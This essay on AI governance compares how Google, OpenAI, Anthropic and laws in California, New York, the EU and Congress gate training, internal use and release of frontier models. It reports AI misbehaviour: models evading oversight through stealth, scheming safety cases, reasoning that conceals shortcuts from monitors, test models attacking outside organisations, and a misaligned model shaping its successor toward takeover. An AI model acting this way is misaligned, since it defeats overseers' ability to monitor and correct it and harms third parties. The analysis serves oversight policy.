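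Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April 2026, is in force and is the latest that Google DeepMind lists. It replaces "large-scale" with "high-risk". An internal deployment is high-risk if employees use the model for something that could enable a severe threat, and the examples are building internal security infrastructure and automating AI research. This is a better test than scale, because five engineers who let a model rewrite the access controls may pose a greater risk than ten thousand employees who use it to summarise meetings.

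Version 3.1 of the framework requires Google to reduce misalignment risk to an acceptable level for external deployment and high-risk internal deployment, but "not further development". To continue training a model past one of the thresholds, Google only has to judge that its security is adequate. Security here means preventing anyone, including the model itself, from stealing or altering the weights. The framework recommends stronger security for more capable models, but it also lets Google accept the level other developers apply to similar models.

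The exemption partly fits the argument for a lower bar during isolated training. But the framework exempts all further development, and OpenAI's experience over the summer showed that agents under test can do real damage when the isolation fails. The research model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release, so a review tied to deployment would not have covered it until staff wanted to use it, if they ever did.

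### A threshold for misalignment

The misalignment levels in version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* were exploratory. They had no explicit criteria for accepting the risk, so reaching one did not require any specific response.

Version 3.1 has a working threshold in a new class that Google calls Tracked Capability Levels, which cover significant but not severe harm. A model reaches this threshold when it has enough situational awareness and stealth that, without more safeguards, Google "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control. Situational awareness is the ability to discover and use relevant facts about the model's own deployment, and stealth is the ability to get past basic oversight. Under the "cannot rule out" wording, doubt about the model's abilities rightly counts towards the threshold.

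Google periodically assesses how much misalignment risk remains from a model past the threshold. It can accept the risk if it concludes either that its safeguards are good enough or that the model is very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous. Only the second conclusion comes close to an affirmative alignment case, but Google may rely on whichever is easier to support. If an assessment finds the risk from internal use unacceptable, Google will add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning in high-risk work.

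Monitoring of that kind works only if the reasoning shows what the model is doing, and training can make the reasoning less revealing. If a developer penalised a model for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning, the model might take fewer shortcuts, or it might take just as many without mentioning them. The reasoning would look equally free of shortcuts in both cases. OpenAI's test of how easily it can monitor a model addresses this problem, but a developer would need to repeat the test after each further round of training.

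A full safety case is compulsory only at the higher levels for machine learning research. A model reaches the acceleration level if people have used it to speed up AI development and progress is substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost.

A model can't have accelerated research until researchers have used it, so it may cross the acceleration level only after months of the use that the safety case is supposed to justify. A review at that point comes too late to approve the earlier use, but it can decide whether to continue or apply to the next model. Google's alert thresholds, set slightly earlier than the levels, should give some warning, and its assessors can use the company's own rate of progress as evidence.

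The stealth threshold has a similar problem. The framework schedules the formal assessment of a new model's capabilities before its first *external* deployment, but internal use normally comes earlier. Google also checks models for important new abilities after further training, and says that it manages risk throughout development "as appropriate". It could therefore assess a model before internal use, but it hasn't committed to doing so.

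### What Google has published on Gemini 4 Argon

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) outlines Google's approach to safety and security for the model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), released in October 2026, covers loss of control separately from misuse. It assesses the model against the thresholds for stealth and research, then assesses the risk of losing control more broadly and states the assumptions behind that assessment. It then assesses alignment, covering cheating, overreach and specification gaming, in which a model meets the literal terms of a task but misses its purpose.

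In the report, Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and found that models were automating some parts of the work with people still involved. If both findings are right, Argon falls short of the acceleration and automation levels. The framework would then require no safety case about misalignment for either internal use or release, but Google assessed the risk anyway.

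### An outside review of Google's earlier safety case

Google DeepMind had published a safety case about scheming in 2025, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It set out to show that the model was unable to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own, and so avoided the harder task of showing that it had no such goals. The argument has two parts:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both basic situational awareness and the stealth of a top human expert.
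2. Tests show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them.

Six external reviewers examined this argument for about a day a week over three months. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) praise Google for publishing the argument and call it unusually explicit about its structure and some of its weak points. They also raise several serious problems, most of which concern the safety case's purpose.

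They couldn't tell whether Google had used it to decide whether to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or had written it as research. It didn't define "severe harm", so they had to define it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. It was also unclear whether "the model" included the tools, memory and other software around it.

"Internal deployment" was just as vague. It could have meant deployment to a research team or to the whole of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees and products such as Search, Android, Chrome and Gmail. A safety case adequate for the research team could be far too weak for the whole company, because the exposure is so different. Version 3.1 has since defined high-risk internal deployment, which helps clarify purpose but leaves the size of the deployment and the model's permissions to be settled case by case.

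Barrett and colleagues also doubted the first step of the argument. Google had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops human employees from causing severe harm, so a model under comparable oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause it. The reviewers found this analogy intuitive but poorly supported by evidence, and gave two counter-examples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

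Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. Both cases were also accidents, which are not quite the same as sabotage because nobody involved was trying to hide anything. Still, the CrowdStrike case alone weakens the premise, because it shows that one bad change can pass through ordinary controls and do enormous harm before anyone reacts. A misaligned model with access to such a system might only need to make a change that looked like a mistake.

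If a model can cause severe harm with less stealth than Google assumed, showing that it lacks top-level stealth proves much less. The conclusion would not follow even if the evidence in the second step were sound.

The case was also likely to go out of date. Situational awareness and some of the skills needed for stealth make a model more useful, so the company was working to improve the same abilities that the argument assumed the model lacked. Barrett and colleagues wanted the safety case to specify which behaviour would invalidate it. An argument from inability needs such a condition more than most arguments do, because ordinary commercial progress will eventually make it invalid.

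### Which decisions require proof of alignment

The two companies' current rules on misalignment differ most over training and ordinary internal use.

| Decision | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Continue training | Containment and monitoring; extra safeguards during development at Critical | Adequate security for models past a threshold; no required review of misalignment |
| Use internally | Tests of alignment and of how easily the company can monitor the model | For models past a threshold, a review before high-risk uses; either safeguards or alignment evidence can satisfy it |
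| Release | Wider alignment tests; outside testing of the most capable models | Capability assessment before first release; the same kind of review for models past a threshold |

OpenAI comes closer than Google to requiring evidence of alignment before internal use, because its tests apply when a frontier model leaves the research environment, whatever the model's capability rating. Google's rules specify more precisely which internal uses are dangerous. A policy stronger than either would combine the two, testing every new model before staff can use it and requiring a stricter review before it is used on security systems or training code.

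Neither company says how good the evidence has to be. OpenAI doesn't publish the score at which a model would fail its alignment tests, how long the tests take, or how much weakness in monitoring it would tolerate if a model otherwise behaved well. Google promises to reduce risk to "an acceptable level" without defining that level, and says that its judgments will often be partly subjective. Google also doesn't put a number on severe harm in its framework, whereas OpenAI does.

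Google's framework is also unclear about who makes the decision. It assigns the decision to "the appropriate governance function", and its governance section is a single paragraph that mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, welcomes the new thresholds but finds the governance section thin and the framework still dependent on internal judgment, with little accountability to outsiders. OpenAI does name the bodies involved, although its leadership can overrule the advisory group.

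These omissions matter most for models near a threshold. Google considers a model acceptable for further development and deployment if it reaches none of the company's levels, so a model judged to fall just short on stealth could start working on training code without a misalignment review. OpenAI would have to run the tests on the same model first, but outsiders cannot know what result would bar it from the code.

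## Holding back release while a model is used internally

When a developer isn't sure that a model is safe, holding back its release protects the public from people who would misuse the model. It does much less about misalignment if staff keep using the model to write training code, and it makes outsiders wait longer to see what the strongest models can do. Anthropic held models back twice in 2026, first in the spring with Claude Mythos Preview and again in November.

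### Mythos Preview's four months inside Anthropic

Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to its staff on 24 February, after the 24-hour check. On 7 April it announced the model and gave it to selected partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing software flaws. The main worry was misuse. A model that finds flaws quickly gives an advantage to whoever gets it first, and Anthropic wanted defenders to have that advantage.

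Bau (2026), in *Dario's weird race to the top*, praised the company for holding back while it was competing fiercely with OpenAI and earning a great deal of money from coding agents. He expected investors and the national security establishment to press for an end to the pause so they could exploit the technology for profit or military advantage.

The public still had no access in late June, four months after internal use began, when *Beware delaying public deployment* criticised the delay. Anthropic opened Mythos-class models more widely that month, but the US government placed export controls on Claude Fable, the company's line of models for general use. The government also restricted the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The controls on Fable may have delayed its internal use too, though not its development. A later version was public by 12 September, since Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic wants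 to slow AI down*, mentions writing with the help of Fable 5.1.

Staff were using Mythos Preview in model training while its release was restricted, so the restriction applied to outside users, who were the least able to give the model any influence over its successors.

### What Anthropic paused in November

On 30 November Dario Amodei announced several delays, and some news reports confused them. The six-week delay applies to pretraining, the first phase of training, according to the paragraph of his essay reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). The pause in general release is a separate measure. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) applied the six weeks to the release of the newest model.

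| What Anthropic delayed | Stated reason | What would end the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next model, by at least six weeks | Security of the model weights and quality of alignment | Enough progress by January to satisfy the company |
| General release of new frontier models | Misuse classifiers below the standard that more capable models need | Better classifiers |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | Further testing, stronger monitoring and controls | Completion of that work |

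The pause in release addresses the risk of misuse. Classifiers of this kind are meant to detect people seeking help with an attack, and improving them provides no evidence about a model's goals. Misalignment is a reason for the other two delays. Amodei separates the two risks in much the same way. He writes that the risk of misuse depends on a developer's safeguards and how it tests them, while the risk of losing control depends on how carefully the developer trains a model, how well it can see what the model is doing, and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong.

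Anthropic restricted internal use in November, an improvement on the spring, when it had done so only for the first day. However, Amodei described the November restriction in the past tense, so the company may have lifted it before he announced it. CyberScoop treats the model with limited internal use as the same one that Anthropic was keeping from the public. If that is correct, staff may already have had full use of the model while outsiders waited for better classifiers.

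According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), which quotes a TechCrunch report, Anthropic also continued smaller experiments and expected them to make up some of the lost time, though far from all of it. During the delay it planned to fix security holes, build highly restricted computing clusters for sensitive models, replace outside software with its own, and clean up its training data and reinforcement learning tasks. Only the cleanup is aimed directly at alignment, although the restricted clusters would help contain a misaligned model as well as prevent theft.

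### Is the pause real?

One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining a group of models and would now use its computing power for later stages of their training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that if the announcement were a cover for racing ahead, someone inside the company would probably expose it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and is sometimes forced to act by pressures that aren't obvious.

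The staffing changes count against the cynical view that Anthropic delayed the release only for good publicity. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. It could have sought publicity without moving so many people. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent that morning, so investors do not seem to have regarded the delay as a disaster.

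Amodei denied that any incident had prompted the delay in pretraining. He said the company was holding itself to a higher standard of safety (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The delay is therefore an unusual case of a developer refusing to start a larger training run because its alignment methods weren't yet good enough. But the test in January is whether Anthropic is satisfied with its own progress, and outsiders can't easily check that judgment.

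### How much time the delays buy

Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. Both views can be right, because one model may arrive six weeks late while the research that leads to dangerous models hardly slows down.

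Anthropic's other measure, the 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, has a larger effect in the same forecasting model. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept this up throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians from very wide distributions, so the exact figures don't mean much, but the comparison suggests that a short restriction on internal use, repeated for every model, slows automation more than one longer delay to a training run.

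*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) argues that a 14-day wait is far too short. It compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's offer to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Häggström makes the optimistic assumption that six more generations of Claude will come between the start of runaway self-improvement and the most dangerous capabilities, and even then the waits would total only 84 days.

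### The argument for earlier release

A pause in release does nothing to slow a developer's own research. *Beware delaying public deployment* therefore recommends, tentatively, that a developer should not delay release unless it also slows down development and internal use. The post considers two kinds of takeover together, one by a misaligned AI and one by an AI that serves a single person or a small group. Either could come about as follows:

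1. A company uses a model internally, and the model can do AI research by itself.
2. The company uses it to build a more capable model.
3. The company releases the new model, which takes over if it has both the desire and the ability. Otherwise the company puts it to work on research, and the cycle starts again.

By the third step, when the disaster comes, the earlier model has already shaped the new one's goals. Delaying the earlier model's release does even less good, because that model is already in use inside the company. This was roughly the situation with Mythos Preview. The post judged that the model posed no significant risk of a global catastrophe and tentatively concluded that Anthropic should have released it soon after training.

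Delaying release also has drawbacks. People outside the company learn what a model can do mostly by using it, and they try things its developer never thought of. If they get each model four months late, they are always reacting to the situation as it was four months ago. If AI doubled the speed of research, those four months would contain what used to be eight months of progress, so the public would fall further behind even if the delay stayed the same.

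The post illustrates this with *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario of how superintelligence might arrive. In the story, only the leading company and a few senior officials see AI begin to improve itself rapidly. The public has models that are months behind, which is partly why nobody takes effective action. A story isn't evidence, but a legislature could plausibly be slow to respond to something that almost none of its members had seen.

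A wide gap between internal and released models also concentrates power, because the company, and perhaps its government, has abilities that nobody else can match. Misalignment makes this worse, because if a model secretly pursued its own goals, the people relying on it would have an advantage over everyone who might have stopped them.

Holding back release probably affects misalignment most directly through safety research. Outside researchers can use a stronger model to automate more of their work, and they can study its behaviour. Until it is released, they have to develop their methods on weaker models and hope the results carry over.

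It is less clear how much users would find out about misalignment. Anthropic discovered some of Mythos Preview's worst behaviour only because it could read the model's reasoning and examine its internal activity. A customer who received a correct answer could not have known that the model had found it by a forbidden method. Outsiders would learn a lot from a release about a model's abilities and its ordinary recklessness, but much less about anything it was hiding.

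The public can learn that a model is dangerous without using it. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* thought it mattered that Anthropic had held back Mythos Preview over specific concerns that anyone could understand. Another took the episode as proof that an AI company can send a strong signal and change a lot in politics. A delay can therefore raise awareness for a while if the company explains the reason for it, but the effect would be hard to repeat with every new model.

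### Misuse

An obvious objection to releasing a model sooner is that it will help criminals and terrorists. According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, delay reduces the risk of catastrophic misuse over weeks or months, has an unclear effect over the next few years, and probably increases the risk in the long run. The paper argues that the worst weapons may come from technologies that later superintelligent systems invent, in which case society's general readiness for advanced AI would matter more than any particular defence.

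The answer also depends on the type of weapon. Attackers probably have a bigger advantage over defenders in biology than in cybersecurity. But a developer can refuse dangerous biological requests without hindering many defenders, whereas refusing to help find flaws in computer systems would also hinder defenders, who need to find the same flaws as attackers.

Developers could try to keep public models permanently behind the ones they give defenders, so that defenders always have a head start. Project Glasswing was a small version of this. The post describes the strategy as possibly the best one against misuse in the near to medium term, but expensive and fragile. It would take great discipline, and if public models ever caught up in one jump, society might be less prepared than if it had adapted in small steps.

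The post's judgement that misuse of Mythos-level models posed quite a low catastrophic risk soon became outdated. OpenAI has since rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity, and Anthropic has found its own classifiers inadequate. Small differences between classifiers matter a good deal because an attacker can keep trying. If a classifier blocks 90 per cent of independent attempts, someone who tries ten times has a 65 per cent chance of getting through. If it blocks 99 per cent, the chance falls to about 10 per cent.

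The November pause is easier to defend than an open-ended delay because Anthropic has named a specific thing it needs to improve, and waiting is worth more when something useful happens in the meantime. This argument supports keeping the model from the public, but it doesn't justify unrestricted use by staff during the wait.

### Help for competitors

Another downside of release, plausibly the largest according to the post, is that other companies can use a released model to automate their own AI research, or train their models on its answers. Dangerous capabilities then arrive sooner, and the leading company has a smaller lead to use for safety work. The post's guess is still that the benefits of release are greater.

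This is a hard trade-off, because a lead that might let a developer slow down also concentrates power. A developer could block the use of its model for frontier AI research, as Anthropic has begun trying to do. But this might also block some of the outside safety researchers whom release is supposed to help, since much of their work involves training and testing models in similar ways. The developer would need to approve those researchers separately, which would mean choosing who gets access.

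### Access for chosen outsiders

A company could also give a model to outside researchers, officials and businesses without releasing it to everyone. A footnote in the post offers the guess that this loses most of the benefits of release. That seems right for public awareness and the concentration of power, because access for a few dozen organisations doesn't show everyone else what is coming, and the company still decides which organisations get it.

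I expect limited access to reveal more about misalignment than the footnote suggests, as long as the company picks the right people and lets them see enough. By November, Anthropic had given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture what CyberScoop describes as "employee-like access" to its models. An evaluator who can read internal transcripts and try to defeat the monitoring may learn more about sabotage in a month than a million customers would. A partner who uses the model to look for flaws in a bank's software will learn a lot about hacking but very little about how the model behaves when writing training code.

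As with OpenAI's embedded assessments, such access has to begin by the time staff start using the model.

### Two bars that have to move together

When internal use requires less proof of alignment than release, a developer can start using its strongest model before releasing it. During that time, the model helps build the next one, and hardly anyone outside the developer can see it. The dates below are invented and are counted from the end of training.

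| Policy | Research on later models starts | Release | Developer's head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-day check before internal use, long assessment before release | Day 1 | Day 120 | 119 days |
| 14-day wait before research use | Day 14 | Day 120 | 106 days |
| 90-day wait before research use | Day 90 | Day 120 | 30 days |
| Same date for both | Day 120 | Day 120 | None |
| Release first, research use later | Day 120 | Day 30 | None, and outsiders get 90 days first |

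Under any of the first three policies, each month added to the pre-release assessment adds a month to the head start. A regulator or safety team that tightens only the requirements for release therefore makes this problem worse, even if every test it adds is good.

*Beware delaying public deployment* prefers the last policy for models that can nearly or fully automate AI research, though the policy may seem perverse. The post accepts that internal use can help a company assess a model's alignment, but favors doing that assessment where less is at stake. The earlier invented example also set a looser limit for monitored release than for internal use with wide access. A company could let customers use the model for ordinary work, monitor what it did, and only then give it access to the training code.

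The risk of misuse makes this order impractical. The models that most need watching before they do AI research are also likely to be the most useful to attackers, and a company can't responsibly release them until its safeguards are ready. It also wouldn't make sense to require the same misuse safeguards before internal use. If one user in 100,000 were a capable attacker, a release to 100 million people would reach about 1,000 of them, whereas a staff of 5,000 would probably include none.

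A better rule would keep the two questions separate but link their timing. While a developer holds a model back because it could be misused, it should also keep the model away from its successors' training code and data, or let outside evaluators watch that work from the first day. Staff could still use the model for other things. Anthropic's November measures partly do this, but the 14-day wait could end long before the classifiers are good enough to release the model.

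Such a rule would disadvantage the developer that followed it. If a company is three months ahead of its rivals, keeping its best model out of research for 120 days could use up the whole lead. Limiting the model's use only on the most sensitive tasks would slow the company less, though those may well be the tasks where the model saves the most time.

Release standards cannot restrict a model that a company keeps for internal use, as Anthropic plans to do with Model 2. Anthropic's head start with that model has no end date.

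## Which decisions the law attaches duties to

A law covers a model like Anthropic's Model 2 only if it attaches duties to internal use or training as well as to release, and lawmakers have so far only partly done this. The laws in California, New York and the European Union are clearest about release. They also require developers to assess the risks of internal use, though the point at which that duty begins is often open to dispute. They require very little before a training run, and none of them sets a standard of proof for alignment.

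### California's SB 53

California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes it as the first law of its kind in the United States. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

California's SB-53 requires a developer to post a report on its website before it makes a new frontier model available to third parties (Mayer Brown, *California Enacts SB-53*, 2025). Large developers must also include the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and disclose whether outside evaluators took part. According to the law firm DWT (2025), a company that already puts this information in its system cards needs to do nothing more to comply.

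The duties on internal use, which Kwon and Casper set out section by section, apply only to large developers. A developer's published safety framework must cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round its oversight. The developer must review its risk assessments when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally". It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its internal-use assessments every three months. According to the bill tracker Plural Policy, these summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public can't see them.

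SB 53 therefore attaches a duty to the decision to use a model internally, but the duty is weak. The law doesn't define "extensively", so a developer might think that fifty engineers trying out a model for a month doesn't count, and an official might disagree. It also sets no minimum for the assessment, so Anthropic's 24-hour check on Mythos Preview would seem to be enough, as would a one-hour check. State guidance could settle some of this. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices in implementing the law to affect AI governance well beyond the state.

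The law attaches fewer duties to training. A California Assembly committee analysis shows that the definition of catastrophic risk covers a model's development and storage as well as its use and deployment. But a developer takes on no separate duty when it starts a training run or decides to continue one.

California's Attorney General enforces the law and can seek civil penalties, but no official has to approve a model before the company uses or releases it. The law requires large developers to implement their safety frameworks as well as publish them, so a company's own promises can become legal duties. This may give the law more force, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

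Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that under the California and New York laws, such incidents include a model using deception to evade its developer's controls. This reporting duty is the closest either law comes to addressing misalignment itself, and it applies only after the model has misbehaved.

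### New York's registration rule

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. Its duties on release and internal use are nearly identical to California's, and neither law defines "extensively". Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. But Kwon and Casper found no protection for whistleblowers in the New York law, and it covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state.

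The RAISE Act also requires large developers to register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and to renew the registration every two years. So one duty does begin before training. Registration gives officials a list of the companies building frontier models, but it doesn't require a developer to show that a training run is safe.

Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act goes a little further, according to the Chinese legal commentary *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (Huxiu, 2026). The act explicitly lists development among the activities that trigger regulation and provides for annual outside audits, although its main disclosure duties still depend on deployment.

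### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose AI on providers of the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk". They must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, according to the compliance firm Nemko Digital. These duties have applied since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to investigate companies, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to Tech Policy Press.

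Developers can meet their duties by following a Code of Practice or by complying in another way. The Code calls for developers to assess systemic risk throughout a model's life, including during development, but they owe the regulator a detailed report only when they place the model on the market. Kwon and Casper found that for a model used only inside the company, regulators would mainly receive a general description of the company's safety procedures, plus reports of any serious incidents.

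### Does testing before release count as research?

It isn't clear that the Act covers a model that is still being tested. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market or put into service. Article 2(6) excludes systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

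On a plain reading, these provisions exclude much of what happened in the summer of 2026, when models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing attacked outside organisations. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, points out that an OpenAI research model meant only for internal use had the broadest confirmed role in the attack on Hugging Face. Huxiu regards this as a structural loophole, because the duties to test and secure a model depend on placing it on the market. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers also think the research exemption covers testing.

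The opposing argument begins with the phrase "put into service", which includes supplying a system for the developer's own use. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines four readings of the Act that would cover internal deployment, along with the possible exceptions. Kwon and Casper rely on this work. On this argument, a model is in service once staff use it in their jobs, so the exclusion in Article 2(8) no longer applies, because it covers only what happens beforehand. Article 2(6) is meant for cases such as models that researchers deliberately make misaligned in order to study them, and it doesn't exempt a company that uses a model to build commercial products.

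One difficulty is that the Act's main provision on scope mentions general-purpose models only in connection with the market. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory text, helps by treating a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. It excludes models used only for purely internal processes, which SAIG summarises as those with no consequences for third parties or for people's rights. That description would be hard to apply to a model that writes the training code for a product with millions of users.

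This is a good argument for covering internal use but a much weaker one for covering tests, because a model in a sandbox isn't doing the company's ordinary work yet. If a company plans to put a model on the market, a regulator could argue that the duty to assess the model's risks extends to how the company tests it. That reasoning hardly works for a research model that the company never intends to release or use.

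There is also a case for keeping the exemption broad. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the Act often fails to account for how AI researchers work, so a narrower exemption could burden universities as well as OpenAI. One solution would be to end the exemption when containment ends, so that a company would lose it if its agents reached the internet, but a university testing a small model offline would keep it.

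### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The EU's AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's attacks. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient. The Office's requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. Constantin adds that the security questions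 included whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

The Commission could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. If it finds a breach, it can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales.

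Bloomberg's sources say the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk properly during internal research. If courts uphold that interpretation, the Act will cover some of the work developers do before anyone uses a model, when they rely most on containment. If they reject it, a developer could repeat the same badly contained test without breaching these duties.

The duty to report incidents raises the same problem. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act required a report in that case but may not require one in future cases.

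### Three bills in Congress

The United States has no federal law on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, without overriding stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The original version, introduced on 23 July, required model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that varied by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill, which Representative Lori Trahan has since revised, contains no binding federal safety standards. One supporter of the July version, quoted by Capitol Releases,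 argued that the technology changes too quickly for fixed rules and that competing independent verifiers would do better. But competition could make the verifiers lenient if developers can choose among them.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with testing done by independent organisations. Hashim and colleagues regard this as putting the Trump administration's current practice into law. Moving the decision on release outside the company would be a large change. But the approval requirement would not delay internal use, so each extra month the regulator took would add a month to the developer's head start in using the model.

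The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face could cost the developer money even if the model was still being tested.

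The draft also goes further on training than the other two bills. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities or how much goes into developing them. CAISI could also require a given level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Like Anthropic's 14-day wait, a limit on speed would allow time for tests without setting a standard of proof.

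The Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most of the Act would not take effect for 18 months. That is a long time in this industry. Within nine months of its staff starting to use Mythos Preview, Anthropic had built Model 2 and released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2. The White House is moving faster with a narrower measure. It has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

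In September a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had asked the Senate for something close to the SAFE AI Act. In a letter published by ARI (2026), the coalition called for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and more examination of models before both internal and external deployment. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a separate bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would ban superintelligence permanently, however good a developer's evidence of alignment was.

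### The laws and bills compared

The table includes one older federal proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025.

| Law or bill | Decision that triggers a duty | What the developer must show | To whom | Who can stop the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Release; extensive internal use | How it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, and the results | The public for release; a state office, confidentially, for internal use | Nobody in advance; the Attorney General can seek penalties |
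| RAISE Act (New York) | As in California; registration also comes before development | As in California, plus a registration statement | The public and state officials | Nobody in advance |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Release; probably internal use; testing is disputed | That it has assessed and reduced systemic risk | The AI Office | No approval in advance; the Commission can order corrective measures and fine |
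| Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Release, for the ban; development, for the duty to hand over material | Code, training data and weights on request | The Department of Energy | The law would bar release by a developer that did not comply |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | No single decision in the July version, which relied on audits and ongoing assessments | How it manages risk; no binding federal safety standard | Independent verifiers and a new regulator | The government, for dangerous models |
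| MONITOR Act (bill) | Release | Enough to win approval | Independent verifiers and a new regulator | The regulator, by refusing approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Internal use and release; possible limits on development | That the model meets government safety standards | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary, by blocking release or ordering an emergency halt |

### Kwon and Casper's three gaps

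Kwon and Casper completed their survey in January 2026, before the summer's attacks and the three newer bills. They found three gaps that could let internal use escape oversight: unclear scope, assessments that don't keep up with changing models, and regulators' lack of information. All three remain in the laws enacted so far, although the SAFE AI Act would narrow each.

The Risk Evaluation Act defined deployment as giving someone access to a model outside the developer's custody, so its ban on deploying a model without complying could not apply to one that never left that custody. The MONITOR Act similarly requires approval only for release. The SAFE AI Act removes the biggest ambiguity by naming internal deployment, but it would still need to specify when an experiment becomes a deployment, since staff may come to rely on a model gradually.

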